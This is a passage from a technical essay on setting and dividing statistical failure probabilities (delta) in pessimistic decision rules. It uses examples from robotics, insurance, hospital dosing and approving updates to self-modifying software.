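Sometimes nobody has a believable value for π. A new kind of controller has no track record, and the people who submit controllers for testing may change their behaviour once they know what the test requires. The evaluator may still be able to say how much a false bound would cost. With n trials and rewards between 0 and 1, one approach is to choose the δ that minimises

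√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + δL

Here L is the loss if the bound is false, in the same units as the reward. The square root is Hoeffding's margin, which represents the loss from caution. By Jiang and Xie's argument, while the bounds hold, a pessimistic rule's maximum loss shrinks with the margin. That loss can reach about twice the margin if the best option did badly in its trials by chance, but doubling the margin term has the same effect on the best δ as halving L.

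Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ = 1 / ( 2L √( 2n ln(1/δ) ) )

Since δ is on both sides, the evaluator has to start with a guess and substitute it a few times. With 1,000 trials, the answers are:

| L | Best δ | Margin | Expected loss from failures (δL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.100 | 0.0025 |

Making the loss a thousand times larger reduces the best δ by a factor of about 1,500 but increases the margin by only about half, so the extra caution seems to sacrifice little. In the two-cost calculation, however, a cost ratio of 1,000 meant refusing 79% of good options. The margin calculation suits choices among options that are all available, where an extra 0.03 of margin might lead the rule to settle for a slightly worse one. The two-cost calculation suits decisions to approve or refuse, where an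 option has to clear a fixed floor and the same 0.03 can decide whether it passes. With a floor of 0.55 and a margin of 0.080, an option with a true success rate of 0.60 would fail about 97% of the time.

The rewards run from 0 to 1, so L = 1 is the largest loss the reward can measure. A larger L makes sense only if a failure does harm that the reward leaves out. For example, a delivery robot's reward might depend only on delivery speed, even though a robot that fails could run someone over.

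The term δL probably overstates the danger, since δ is only an upper limit on the failure probability and a bound that is slightly too high does little harm. But the margin grows this slowly as δ shrinks only when rewards have a known and fairly narrow range. A small δ requires a much larger margin when losses have a heavy tail.

The estimate of L can be rough, provided it errs on the high side. If the true L is 1,000, the lowest possible total is 0.083. An evaluator who used 10,000 instead would get 0.087, and one who used 100 would get 0.107. Someone who can't decide between two estimates should generally use the larger one.

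### Why bandit researchers use 1/T

The same reasoning explains why researchers often set δ = 1/T in bandit problems, where a learner chooses one option in each of T rounds and sees only that option's reward. Many bandit algorithms add the margin to each option's average to encourage the learner to try uncertain options, but δ controls the size of the margin in the same way.

If a bound fails, the learner might choose badly in every round and lose up to 1 each time, so L is at most T. The price of caution grows much more slowly. A learner keeps collecting data as it goes, and it stops choosing an inferior option once the data are clear enough. The total loss from trying inferior options is therefore roughly c ln(1/δ) for some constant c that depends on how far apart the options are. The evaluator wants to minimise

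c ln(1/δ) + δT

and the minimum is at δ = c/T. Using 1/T amounts to taking c = 1. It limits the expected loss from failures to about one unit of reward, however long the learner runs.

Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an algorithm that gives each bound a failure probability of δ/T², where T is the number of rounds. Over the whole run, false bounds add less than one to the expected number of times the algorithm chooses any given inferior option. The main term is 8 ln(T²/δ) divided by the square of the gap between that option and the best one. With δ = 0.05, extending the run from a thousand rounds to a million raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 30.6, so the main term less than doubles.

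People sometimes use 1/T for δ in problems where it isn't appropriate. Suppose a hospital picks one dosing policy from old records and uses it a million times without learning from the results. Each use gives up the same margin and carries the same risk of failure, so the total margin and the expected loss from failure both grow a million times larger, and the best δ stays the same. The convention also assumes that the loss in one round is at most 1. If a single round can injure someone, the loss from a failure could be far greater than T, and the evaluator should use that larger loss instead.

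### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Both calculations assume that we can specify how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, which hurricane insurers often can't do. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, who worked with a large insurer, describe the problem in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. The British regulator requires insurers to hold enough capital to go bust at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable records on how often hurricanes strike. Insurers therefore buy predictions from modelling companies. One leading company uses 13 models, some of which contradict each other. Some assume that the Atlantic will eventually return to a quieter phase like that of the 1970s and 1980s. Others attribute that quiet period mainly to volcanic particles cooling the sea, and so don't expect it to return.

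The usual solution is to average the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that fit past data better. The average doesn't show how much the models disagree. Ten models that all predict 1% and ten whose predictions range from 0.1% to 3% can produce the same average, and an insurer that maximises expected value will treat the two cases alike.

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule for such cases in 1982. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, explains it with a simplified version of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 green ones, and another holds 100 balls, all red or green, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or green. No single set of probabilities can explain this, because red and green can't both be less likely than 50% in the second urn. Gärdenfors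 and Sahlin argue that people prefer the first urn because its probabilities rest on better evidence and so are more reliable.

Under this rule, a person starts with every set of probabilities consistent with their information, ranks the sets by reliability, and drops any that fall below a threshold. They then calculate each option's expected value under every remaining set and pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

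Suppose someone can pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 if a ball from the second urn is red. If they rule out proportions of red outside 45% to 55%, their worst-case expected payoff is $45, so they take the bet. If they rule out only those outside 30% to 70%, it falls to $30, so they refuse.

The threshold works like δ in a statistical bound. Dropping more possibilities gives a higher worst-case value but raises the risk that the true probabilities are among those dropped, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin call epistemic risk. They leave its level to the decision maker. But reliability has no exact scale, so a threshold doesn't guarantee that the decision maker will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

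Weirich notes that the rule lets people choose how much epistemic risk to take but requires them all to look at the worst case among the possibilities they keep. He explores an alternative from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one set of probabilities the person takes seriously. People who dislike risk can count the risk itself as part of each outcome and mark the option down for it. This avoids the threshold, but the person must decide how much to mark down, and Good's rule may permit several options at once, which is a drawback for software that has to choose one.

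### The confidence approach

Gärdenfors and Sahlin tell people to set the threshold according to their attitude to risk, but don't say how it should change from one decision to the next. The economist Brian Hill's confidence approach, which Roussos and colleagues adapt to collections of models, adds a way to adjust the threshold for each decision.

The decision-maker starts with a series of claims about a probability, each wider than the last and deserving at least as much confidence. They sort the claims into a few confidence levels, such as low, medium and high, and rate the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1. A "cautiousness function" gives the confidence level those stakes require. The decision-maker takes the narrowest claim at that level and, in the version Roussos and colleagues use, acts on the worst case within it.

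One example is a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs it $5,000 a year, so its minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. In ten invented models, the probability of a strike ranges from 0.61% to 0.92%. The insurer starts with the best-scoring model's estimate of 0.70% and makes wider claims about the probability by adding the other models one at a time.

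The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 because this contract is its whole business but no lives depend on it. Its cautiousness function requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9. The narrowest range held with medium confidence is 0.68% to 0.76%, and the insurer's worst case is the top of that range, 0.76%.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
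| Confidence approach | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The last row is based on what some underwriters told Roussos and colleagues they do when they distrust the average. The cost of the reserve narrows the relative differences between the three prices. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and spread the reserve over them, the prices would be $970, $1,010 and $1,690. The confidence approach would then charge 4% more than the average and 40% less than the doubled figure, so the insurer could make many sales that the safety factor would rule out.

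One objection is that the insurer made up the important numbers. The hurricane data don't establish that the stakes are 0.75 or that medium confidence should start at 0.6. So the cautiousness function seems to be arbitrary too, like doubling the average.

Roussos and colleagues accept that both the stakes and the function are subjective. They reply that both are attitudes the decision-maker keeps from one decision to the next, while an ad hoc safety factor can change depending on who is present. An insurer that demands medium confidence for a contract must demand at least as much for a more important one. They add that a firm can adopt the function as a policy, and that a government can use public debate to settle it.

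The reply answers the case for the safety factor, but a company can be consistent and still reckless. The function's more important advantage may be that outsiders can inspect it, whereas it's much harder to question a manager who multiplies by two because it feels about right. A regulator can ask why an insurer requires only medium confidence when its survival is at stake, and can compare the answer with the insurer's other decisions.

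The insurer's subjective choice of confidence level also has little effect in this example, because the models' results are close. The price would have been $5,700 at low confidence, the least cautious setting, and $5,910 at high confidence, the most cautious, a difference of only $210.

This approach gives a number for δ only if the claims are built statistically. Roussos and colleagues mention fitting a normal distribution to the models' predictions and using its central 50% and 80% as two of the claims. An organization could then assign a δ to each level of confidence. But this method treats all the models as equally good and ignores that many share assumptions, which can make the ranges too narrow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has allowed for such problems by reporting the central 90% of its models' results as only "likely," which it defines as a probability above 66%.

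Some climate scientists go further and argue that even the full range of current models shows only which outcomes we can't rule out. On that view, the widest range the models support deserves low confidence, and someone has to use judgment to set a wider one for a high-stakes decision. At the extreme, the probability range for the hurricane would run from 0 to 100%. The insurer would then have to charge at least $105,000 for a contract that pays $100,000, and nobody would buy it.

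## Dividing delta among many comparisons in one decision

The hurricane insurer had one contract to price, but a pessimistic rule usually compares several options. Each option has its own bound, and every added bound is another chance that misleading data will produce a false one. Anyone who promises that a decision will rely on a false bound at most 5% of the time has to divide that 5% among all the bounds.

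### The union bound

The usual way to divide delta relies on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To prove this, let N be the number of false bounds among m, and let E[N] be its average over all the datasets that might have been drawn.

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], because N is at least 1 whenever any bound is false.

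E[N] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ, because bound i adds at most δᵢ to the average.

Neither line assumes that the bounds are independent, so the result also covers options that share the same data.

An equal split gives each bound δ/m. In Hoeffding's margin, ln(1/δ) then becomes ln(m/δ):

margin = √( ln(m/δ) / (2n) )

With a total δ of 0.05 and 1,000 trials of each option, the margins are:

| Options (m) | δ for each bound | Margin | Trials per option to get back to 0.039 | Chance that all bounds hold if each uses 0.05 |
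|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.062 | 2,540 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.092 | 5,610 | practically 0 |

The last column shows what happens without the split, assuming the bounds are independent and each fails exactly 5% of the time. All m bounds then hold with probability 0.95ᵐ, so with 14 bounds, at least one is more likely than not to be false. The split prevents this, and even with a million options the margin is only 2.4 times as wide as with one.

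The rule needs all m bounds to hold because it might choose any of the options. In Jiang and Xie's argument, the chosen option is worth at least its own bound, but only if that bound is true, and nobody knows beforehand which option the rule will choose. The rule is also more likely to choose an option whose bound is too high.

Splitting δ can change the choice even between two options. When each bound used δ = 0.05, the rule picked option B over option A, which had far more trials. If 0.05 is the total for the decision, each bound uses 0.025. A's bound is then 0.557 and B's is 0.546, so the rule picks A.

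### The luckiest of 100 policies

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show how skipping the correction affects the confidence level. They measure cost instead of reward, so their rule picks the policy with the lowest upper bound. They imagine 100 identical policies, each evaluated on a fresh set of simulated runs. Because the policies all have the same true cost, the lowest of the 100 bounds holds only if all of them hold. If each bound fails with probability exactly δ, the probability that all 100 hold is (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰.

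Under their theorem, the probability that the winning bound holds is always at least (1 − δ)ᵐ. At the opposite extreme from identical policies, the policies' costs fall in ranges that don't overlap. The policy with the lowest range then wins every time, so only its bound has to hold, and the confidence level stays at 1 − δ. An evaluator who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth has to plan for identical policies.

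The Šidák correction gives each of the m bounds a failure probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For 100 policies and δ = 0.05 this is 0.000513, slightly more than the 0.0005 from the equal split, δ/m. The correction requires independent runs, so an evaluator who reuses random seeds to test every policy in the same simulated environments has to use δ/m instead.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each plan 30 times and computed an upper bound on the 70th percentile of its cost, with δ = 0.2. The bound for a plan is the 24th-lowest of its 30 costs without the correction and the 27th-lowest with it. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound on the winning plan was false more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound was false at most 20% of the time. Vincent and colleagues also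 point out that earlier work on choosing the least risky controller omitted the correction.

### Counting the bounds

The m in δ/m is the number of bounds that the guarantee relies on, which can be much larger than the number of options on the menu. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, describe a learner that announces, before each episode, a range for its expected reward and a limit on how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. A doctor could step in if the announced range were too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, every announcement is true. To achieve this, the learner gives each elementary bound a failure probability of

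δ′ = δ / (5SAH + 4SA + 4S²A)

S is the number of states, or situations the learner can be in, such as a patient's condition. A is the number of available actions, and H is the number of decisions in an episode. The denominator counts the ways the calculation could go wrong. The last column gives this count for 10 states, 40 actions and 5 decisions, the size of a simulated problem in the same paper.

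| What could go wrong | Number of δ′ shares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The learner tries an action in some state far less often than expected | SAH | 2,000 |
| The estimated value of the next state is off | 4SAH | 8,000 |
| The average reward is off | 2SA | 800 |
| The predicted probabilities of the next state are off as a whole | 2SA | 800 |
| The predicted probability of one particular next state is off | 4S²A | 16,000 |

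The total is 27,600. Each estimate can be too high or too low, which doubles the count in every row except the first. The counts in the second and last rows double again because the proof bounds those errors in two different ways. S is squared in the last row because every state can lead to every other state.

With δ = 0.05, δ′ is about 0.0000018. After 1,000 observations of an action in a given state, the basic margin is about 54% wider than it would be if a single bound used the whole 0.05. The user sees one certificate per episode and might assume that it relies on one bound, so a developer who reports δ should also report how many bounds share it.

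The count matters much more in Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. Their method looks for a policy that beats the existing one under every plausible model of how the system moves between states. For each state x and action a, a model is plausible if its probabilities for the next state differ from the estimated ones by no more than

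e(x, a) = √( (2 / N(x, a)) · ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) )

The difference here is the sum of absolute differences over all next states, so it can't exceed 2. N(x, a) is the number of times action a appears in state x in the data. |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The product |X||A| comes from the union bound over all state-action pairs.

The factor 2^|X| comes from a second union bound inside the first. Two probability distributions over next states are far apart only if they assign very different total probabilities to some group of states, such as three particular patient conditions. The second union bound has to cover all 2^|X| possible groups.

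The term ln(2^|X|) equals |X| ln 2, so it grows in proportion to the number of states, even though a logarithm usually keeps the effect of a large count small. With 40 actions, 1,000 observations of each pair and δ = 0.05, the allowed difference is 0.18 for 10 states, 0.40 for 100 states and 1.19 for 1,000 states. In the last case, the set of plausible models is so large that the guarantee is of little use. Making δ a hundred times smaller would increase the allowed difference by only 0.3%, so the evaluator needs a better bound rather than a different δ.

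For their own problem, Dann and colleagues need only the average value of the next state under the best policy to be right, not the probability of every group of next states. That average is a single fixed number for each state, action and decision, so the factor 2^|X| disappears from the main part of their margin.

### Unequal shares

The union bound requires only that the shares add up to no more than δ, so they don't have to be equal. Deciding which comparisons get larger shares is a second value judgment, in addition to the choice of δ.

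Suppose a company relies on two bounds for a delivery robot. It buys insurance according to an upper bound on the collision rate, and promises punctuality according to an upper bound on the share of late deliveries. The robot had no collisions in 10,000 test runs. The company timed only 500 deliveries, of which 10% were late. Relying on a false collision bound would cost 1,000 units and relying on a false lateness bound would cost 1. With a total δ of 0.05, the company could choose any of these splits:

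| δ for collisions | δ for lateness | Bound on collisions per 10,000 runs | Bound on late deliveries | Largest expected loss from false bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 18.3% | 49 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 3.7 | 16.1% | 25 |
| 0.010 | 0.040 | 4.6 | 15.7% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 6.9 | 15.5% | 1 |

In every row, the company can truthfully say that both bounds hold with 95% confidence, but the expected loss in the first row is almost 50 times that in the last. Lateness should get the larger share because a false lateness bound does little harm. A larger share also helps where data are scarce and the bound is expensive to tighten. But the last row almost doubles the collision bound, and perhaps the insurance premium too, so the company must decide how much it will pay to avoid being underinsured.

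If a company cared only about keeping the sum of two Hoeffding margins small, the best shares of delta would be roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so a bound with a quarter of the data would get about twice the share. If the company can estimate the loss from each false bound, it can set each δᵢ by weighing that loss against the margin, instead of starting with a total. It can then add up the δᵢ to find the joint failure probability.

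An evaluator can also give a larger share of δ to an option that seems likely to win. With 100 options, 1,000 trials each and a total δ of 0.05, giving half of δ to one favourite reduces its margin from 0.062 to 0.043, while the margins of the other 99 rise only from 0.062 to 0.064. This helps if the favourite is the best option, but it also gives the favourite an advantage of about 0.02 over its rivals. The evaluator therefore has to fix the shares, like δ itself, before seeing the results, and should publish them.

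### One joint delta or several separate ones

A joint δ limits the probability that at least one bound is false. It suits cases in which any false bound would have much the same consequence, such as a recall. When the harms differ, a joint δ can obscure the chance of the most serious one. In the robot example, the joint δ of 0.05 would allow the collision bound alone to be false 5% of the time.

The Seldonian framework gives each constraint its own failure probability δᵢ. In general, the only limit on the probability of violating at least one constraint is the sum of the δᵢ. For 50 constraints at 0.05 each, that sum is 2.5, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1.

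Adding up the δᵢ is too pessimistic, though, for one common kind of decision. Suppose an evaluator tests a single candidate, chosen without looking at the test data, and approves it only if it passes a separate test for every limit. The evaluator can approve a candidate that breaks the collision limit only if the collision test passes it by mistake, which happens with probability at most δ₁. If the candidate breaks several limits, several tests must all pass it by mistake, which is no more probable than any one of them doing so. The chance of approving a candidate that breaks any limit is therefore at most the largest δᵢ, so each test can use the whole 0.05.

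Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 students and required that the average prediction error for men and for women differ by no more than 0.05, in either direction, with roughly 95% probability. This sets two limits, one on favouring men and one on favouring women, and a predictor can exceed at most one of them. An evaluator could therefore test each limit at δ = 0.05 without splitting δ between them.

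The company with the delivery robot did have to split δ, because it relied on the reported numbers themselves, and either number could be false regardless of the robot's true performance. The same distinction applies to the driving controller that narrowly failed when its evaluators divided 0.10 among nine noise settings. A buyer needs that division to get a list of the settings in which the controller is good enough, but could use 0.10 for each setting if the decision were only whether to accept one particular controller, and it had to pass in all nine.

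Evaluators still have to divide δ among candidates. An evaluator who tests 20 candidates against two limits each, and approves any that pass both, should divide δ by 20 rather than 40.

### Bounds that fail together

The union bound is most accurate when failures rarely coincide. If 100 dosing policies differ only slightly and the evaluator judges them on the same patient records, an unusual set of patients will make all the estimates too high at once. The chance that at least one bound fails is then far below the sum of the individual failure probabilities, and the evaluator has widened the margins more than necessary.

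In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid the waste by accounting for correlations between the errors. They subtract k standard errors from each estimate, where a standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. To find k, they repeatedly simulate random errors with the same correlations as the real ones, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest result. For δ = 0.05, k is the value that this largest result stays below in 95% of the simulations. All the bounds then hold at once with about 95% probability, including the bound for whichever option is chosen.

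For 100 independent options, k is about 3.3, the same as under the union bound. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, k falls to about 2.4. An evaluator who used the union bound in the correlated case would need nearly twice as much data to get margins as narrow as those with the smaller k.

The method also works when the number of options is infinite and δ/m would be zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues divided a budget among eight US programs for adults, using published estimates of how many dollars of benefit each program produces per dollar of net public spending. If the whole budget had to go to one program, the union bound would set k at about 2.5. Because all mixtures of programs depend on the same eight estimates, allowing every possible mixture raises k only to about 3.2, the value the union bound would give for about 70 separate options.

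The program with the highest estimate, $1.39, had a standard error of $1.11, so its lower bound was −$2.14. The rule put 97% of the money into health insurance for single adults, which had an estimate of $1.16 and a standard error of only $0.04, and most of the rest into job training. The lower bound for this mixture was $1.04. If the government had skipped the correction and used 1.645, the value of k for a single option, it would have picked nearly the same mixture but promised about $1.10 instead of $1.04.

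The narrower margins depend on the estimates being close to normally distributed and on the evaluator knowing the correlations or estimating them well. In this example, the researchers assumed that errors in different programs were independent and calculated the standard errors from published intervals. Hoeffding's bound with an equal split requires neither normality nor knowledge of the correlations, so it may be the better choice, despite its wider margins, when a false bound would do serious harm.

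### Controlling the average share of errors

All these methods limit the chance of even one failure. When someone approves hundreds of options at a time, meeting that standard can mean rejecting most of the good ones. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of approvals that are false.

The best-known method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator ranks the options from smallest p-value to largest. To keep the average share of errors among approved options to at most 10% when there are 1,000 options, the evaluator finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than 0.10 × k/1,000, and approves the first k options. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or that their errors tend to move in the same direction.

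Suppose a film service tests 1,000 changes to its recommendations. Of these, 100 are improvements, and their scores average three standard deviations above those of the rest. With a total δ of 0.05, the equal split would approve about 19 of the improvements and almost never a bad change. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% would approve about 72 improvements and 7 bad changes. The service should probably prefer the second result, since a bad change annoys some viewers for a while and the service can reverse it.

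Controlling the average is defensible when the losses from separate errors are small and add up, so that many good approvals can make up for a few bad ones. It is much harder to defend if one error could kill someone or bankrupt the firm. If 79 hospitals each adopt a new insulin policy and seven of the policies are bad, patients at those seven hospitals gain nothing from the improvements elsewhere.

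The average share of bad options also depends on what else is on the list. If a developer adds 900 obviously good options to a list that is allowed to be 10% bad on average, the list can include about 100 more bad options without any new evidence in their favour. If the options differ in how much harm they could do, the evaluator should therefore test the dangerous ones separately.

A limit on a list's average error rate doesn't necessarily hold for every part of the list. A hospital that picks one policy from a list with a 10% error rate can't assume that its choice has a 10% chance of being bad, because the errors may be concentrated among the kind of policies it prefers. If it will use only one policy, it needs a bound that holds for whichever one it picks.

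## Keeping a total error budget over repeated deployments

A hospital that adopts a new dosing policy this year will probably want to replace it in a year or two. The evaluator will then compute a new bound from new records, and that bound has its own chance of being false. The evaluator has to divide δ again, this time among bounds that are computed one by one, possibly without knowing how many there will be.

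### How a fixed delta compounds

If k certificates are independent and each is false with probability δ, the probability that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ

If each deployment's certificate fails independently with probability δ, the probability of at least one failure passes one half at the 14th deployment when δ = 0.05 and at the 69th when δ = 0.01. If the certificates depend on one another, for example because they share data, the union bound still limits this probability to at most kδ over k deployments.

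| Deployments (k) | δ = 0.05, independent | δ = 0.05, any dependence | δ = 0.01, independent | δ = 0.01, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | at most 50% | 9.6% | at most 10% |
| 14 | 51% | at most 70% | 13% | at most 14% |
| 69 | 97% | no limit | 50% | at most 69% |
| 100 | 99.4% | no limit | 63% | no limit |

The table assumes that every certificate could be false. A test that only approves or refuses can make a wrong approval only when the candidate is bad. If one candidate in ten is bad, each test at δ = 0.05 adds at most 0.005 to the risk, and the chance of at least one wrong approval doesn't pass one half until the 139th candidate. An evaluator who can't estimate that fraction has to plan for the figures in the table.

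### What repeated policy improvement guarantees

Daedalus, an incremental version of Thomas and colleagues' safety test, issues a series of policies. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the one already in use. In each round it runs the listed policy with the best predicted performance, collects new records, and uses them to pick and test a new candidate. A candidate that passes joins the list if its predicted performance is better than that of every policy already there. The algorithm then discards the test data, because those data may influence which candidates it picks later.

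In each round, the probability of adding a policy that falls below the floor is at most δ. Over k rounds, the probability of adding at least one such policy is at most min{1, kδ}, as Thomas (2015) gives it in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The conference paper prints this limit as min{1, 2δ}, which is correct only when k is 2. At δ = 0.05, kδ reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so there is no longer a guarantee for the series as a whole. The guarantee for the latest round still holds, and that may be enough if a bad policy does little damage before a better one replaces it.

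Here k counts all tests, including those the candidate failed. If k counted only approvals, a developer could keep resubmitting a bad product with fresh data until it passed. A product that falls just short of the standard would be more likely than not to pass an exact test at δ = 0.05 within 14 attempts.

### A budget for an open-ended series

To limit the failure probability of a whole series to δ, the evaluator can treat δ as an error budget and give each deployment a share. An equal share, δ/K, works for K planned deployments. But as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out, this requires knowing the maximum number of tests in advance. If the series runs longer than planned, no error budget is left for the extra deployments.

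An open-ended series needs shares that shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

add up to exactly δ. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use these shares in some of their simulations. They note that dividing a budget in this way, which statisticians call alpha-spending, works however the tests depend on one another.

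With δ = 0.05, the first deployment's share is 0.030 and the hundredth's is 3 × 10⁻⁶, so at equal sample size Hoeffding's margin is about 1.9 times as wide for the hundredth as for the first. With 1,000 trials, the margin grows from 0.042 to 0.080. For a good option like the earlier one, with a true success rate of 0.60 and a floor of 0.55, the chance of refusal rises from about 29% to 97%. Restoring the original margin would take about 3.6 times as many trials.

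In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply such a budget to software that modifies itself. Their procedure fixes each candidate update and reserves its share of δ before any test results are seen. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up their shares, and restarting the software must not reset the count. In one demonstration with a total δ of 0.05, an update to an image classifier received a share of 0.025 and passed, raising accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The next update received 0.0083 and failed, bringing the total used to two-thirds of the budget.

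There are several ways to divide the error budget. In the table, the total δ is 0.05, and the last two columns assume 100 planned tests. H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19.

| Test | 6δ/(π²k²) | δ/[k(k + 1)] | δ/(kH) | δ/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0096 | 0.0005 |
| 10th | 0.00030 | 0.00045 | 0.00096 | 0.0005 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 0.000005 | 0.000096 | 0.0005 |
| 101st | 0.000003 | 0.000005 | 0 | 0 |

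### Favouring early or late deployments

The first column gives 61% of the budget to the first deployment and 94% to the first ten. A larger share makes it easier to approve a good product but also exposes that product's users to a greater chance of a false certificate. Early users therefore get most of the improvements and most of the risk, while later users may be stuck with an old product that is very hard to replace.

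Tian and Ramdas compare faster and slower rates of decline in a model where good candidates are equally common, and equally easy to detect, throughout the series. In an endless series, slower decline produces more correct approvals. If the series will end at a known point, very slow decline reserves budget for tests that will never happen, so an intermediate rate is best.

Their model gives every correct approval the same value, but later products may have many more users. Extra users multiply both the loss from a wrong refusal and the harm from a false approval, so they don't justify a stricter standard by themselves. A stricter standard makes sense if later products can do more harm relative to their benefits, as might happen when a warehouse robot moves into hospitals.

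A small share of the error budget can make a test much less likely to approve a real improvement. Wu and colleagues considered an update with a true average gain of 0.10, evaluated on at most 512 observations, each +1 or −1. Their test approved it 29% of the time at δ = 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth share of a 0.05 budget. Even the best possible test with 512 observations would approve it only 14.6% of the time at that share.

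They also simulated series of 40 proposed updates. Testing each update at 0.05 led to at least one mistaken approval in about 4% of the series, far below the 87% expected if each update had an independent 5% chance of being approved by mistake. Many of the proposed updates were good, and a preliminary screen removed many of the others. A total budget of 0.05 for each series reduced the 4% to about 0.2%. But where the largest possible gain was 0.10, it also cut the average number of good updates approved from 1.3 to 0.3. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of updates that had no effect, and without the budget at most one series in 2,000 included the approval of a harmful update. The budget was not worth using there, though it could be where bad updates do serious harm.

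*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) compares the budget to wealth and calls it "alpha-death" when the shares become so small that almost nothing can pass. Wu and colleagues prove that approvals must eventually stop if the strength of evidence from one attempt has a fixed limit. For 512 observations, however, their bound on the number of approvals is far too large to predict when approvals will stop.

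Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates that with a total error budget of 1.0 spread over a million proposed changes, a statistical test would approve at most about 87 of them on average, even if all were safe. This limit assumes that the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, the limit rises to about 40,000, and at five, to about 600,000. Moving from one to five takes about 25 times as many trials per test, so a developer who can collect more data can keep approving improvements for a long time. Scrivens also describes a gate that approves only changes it can prove safe and so uses none of the budget. In his largest test, on the language model GPT-2, the proof relied on estimated constants, so the result was only as reliable as those estimates.

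Tian and Ramdas's method, ADDIS-Spending, uses up the budget more slowly. It deducts from the budget only when a test's p-value falls between 0.25 and 0.5, and then deducts four times the level the test used. A borderline bad product's p-value lands in that range a quarter of the time, so the average deduction equals the level used. Good products usually have p-values below that range and very bad ones above it, so testing them usually deducts nothing. The first test gets only a quarter of its usual share, but if ten of the first 99 tests lead to deductions, the hundredth gets about 20 times its usual share. The method requires each test to be independent of earlier ones or to depend only on recent ones, which is doubtful when each release builds on the last and developers keep using the same test data.

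Another option is a renewable budget. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. The budget used on a test becomes available again once the test leaves the window. They say an endless window is too strict in most cases because the budget runs out. But a renewable budget no longer limits the risk over a product's lifetime. If a company is allowed a 5% chance of a bad approval each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 years can reach 64%.

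A lifetime budget also controls the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes. But a hospital's patients and treatments may change a lot in ten years.

### One certificate and many uses

In these formulas, k is the number of certificates, regardless of how many people use each product. If a million people rely on one certificate with δ = 0.05, there is a 5% chance that it is false for all of them, and it cannot be false for only 50,000 of them.

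If 1,000 hospitals instead tested their own policies independently, each with 1,000 patients and the same δ, the expected number of patients under a false certificate could still be 50,000. But they would be spread across about 50 separate failures, and at least one hospital would almost certainly have a false certificate. The single certificate therefore suits people who mainly want to avoid any failure, while separate certificates suit those who mainly want to avoid a failure that affects everybody. But separate tests cost much more, and they give less protection if all the hospitals make the same mistaken assumption.

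The right harm-rate tolerance, p\*, depends on the expected number of uses. Even if a certificate with p\* = 10⁻⁶ is correct, it allows an average of up to 100 harms in 10⁸ uses. If the true rate is near that limit, some harm is almost certain, whatever δ is. A company that expects 10⁸ uses and wants at most one harm on average needs a p\* of 10⁻⁸.

### Recoverable and irreversible errors

If each deployment independently fails with probability δ, the first failure comes, on average, at deployment 1/δ, which is the 20th at δ = 0.05 and the 100th at δ = 0.01. How much this matters depends on whether deployments can continue after a failure.

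Suppose a successful deployment gains 1 unit and a failure loses 10. If the company can recover from failures, the average gain at δ = 0.05 is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 per deployment

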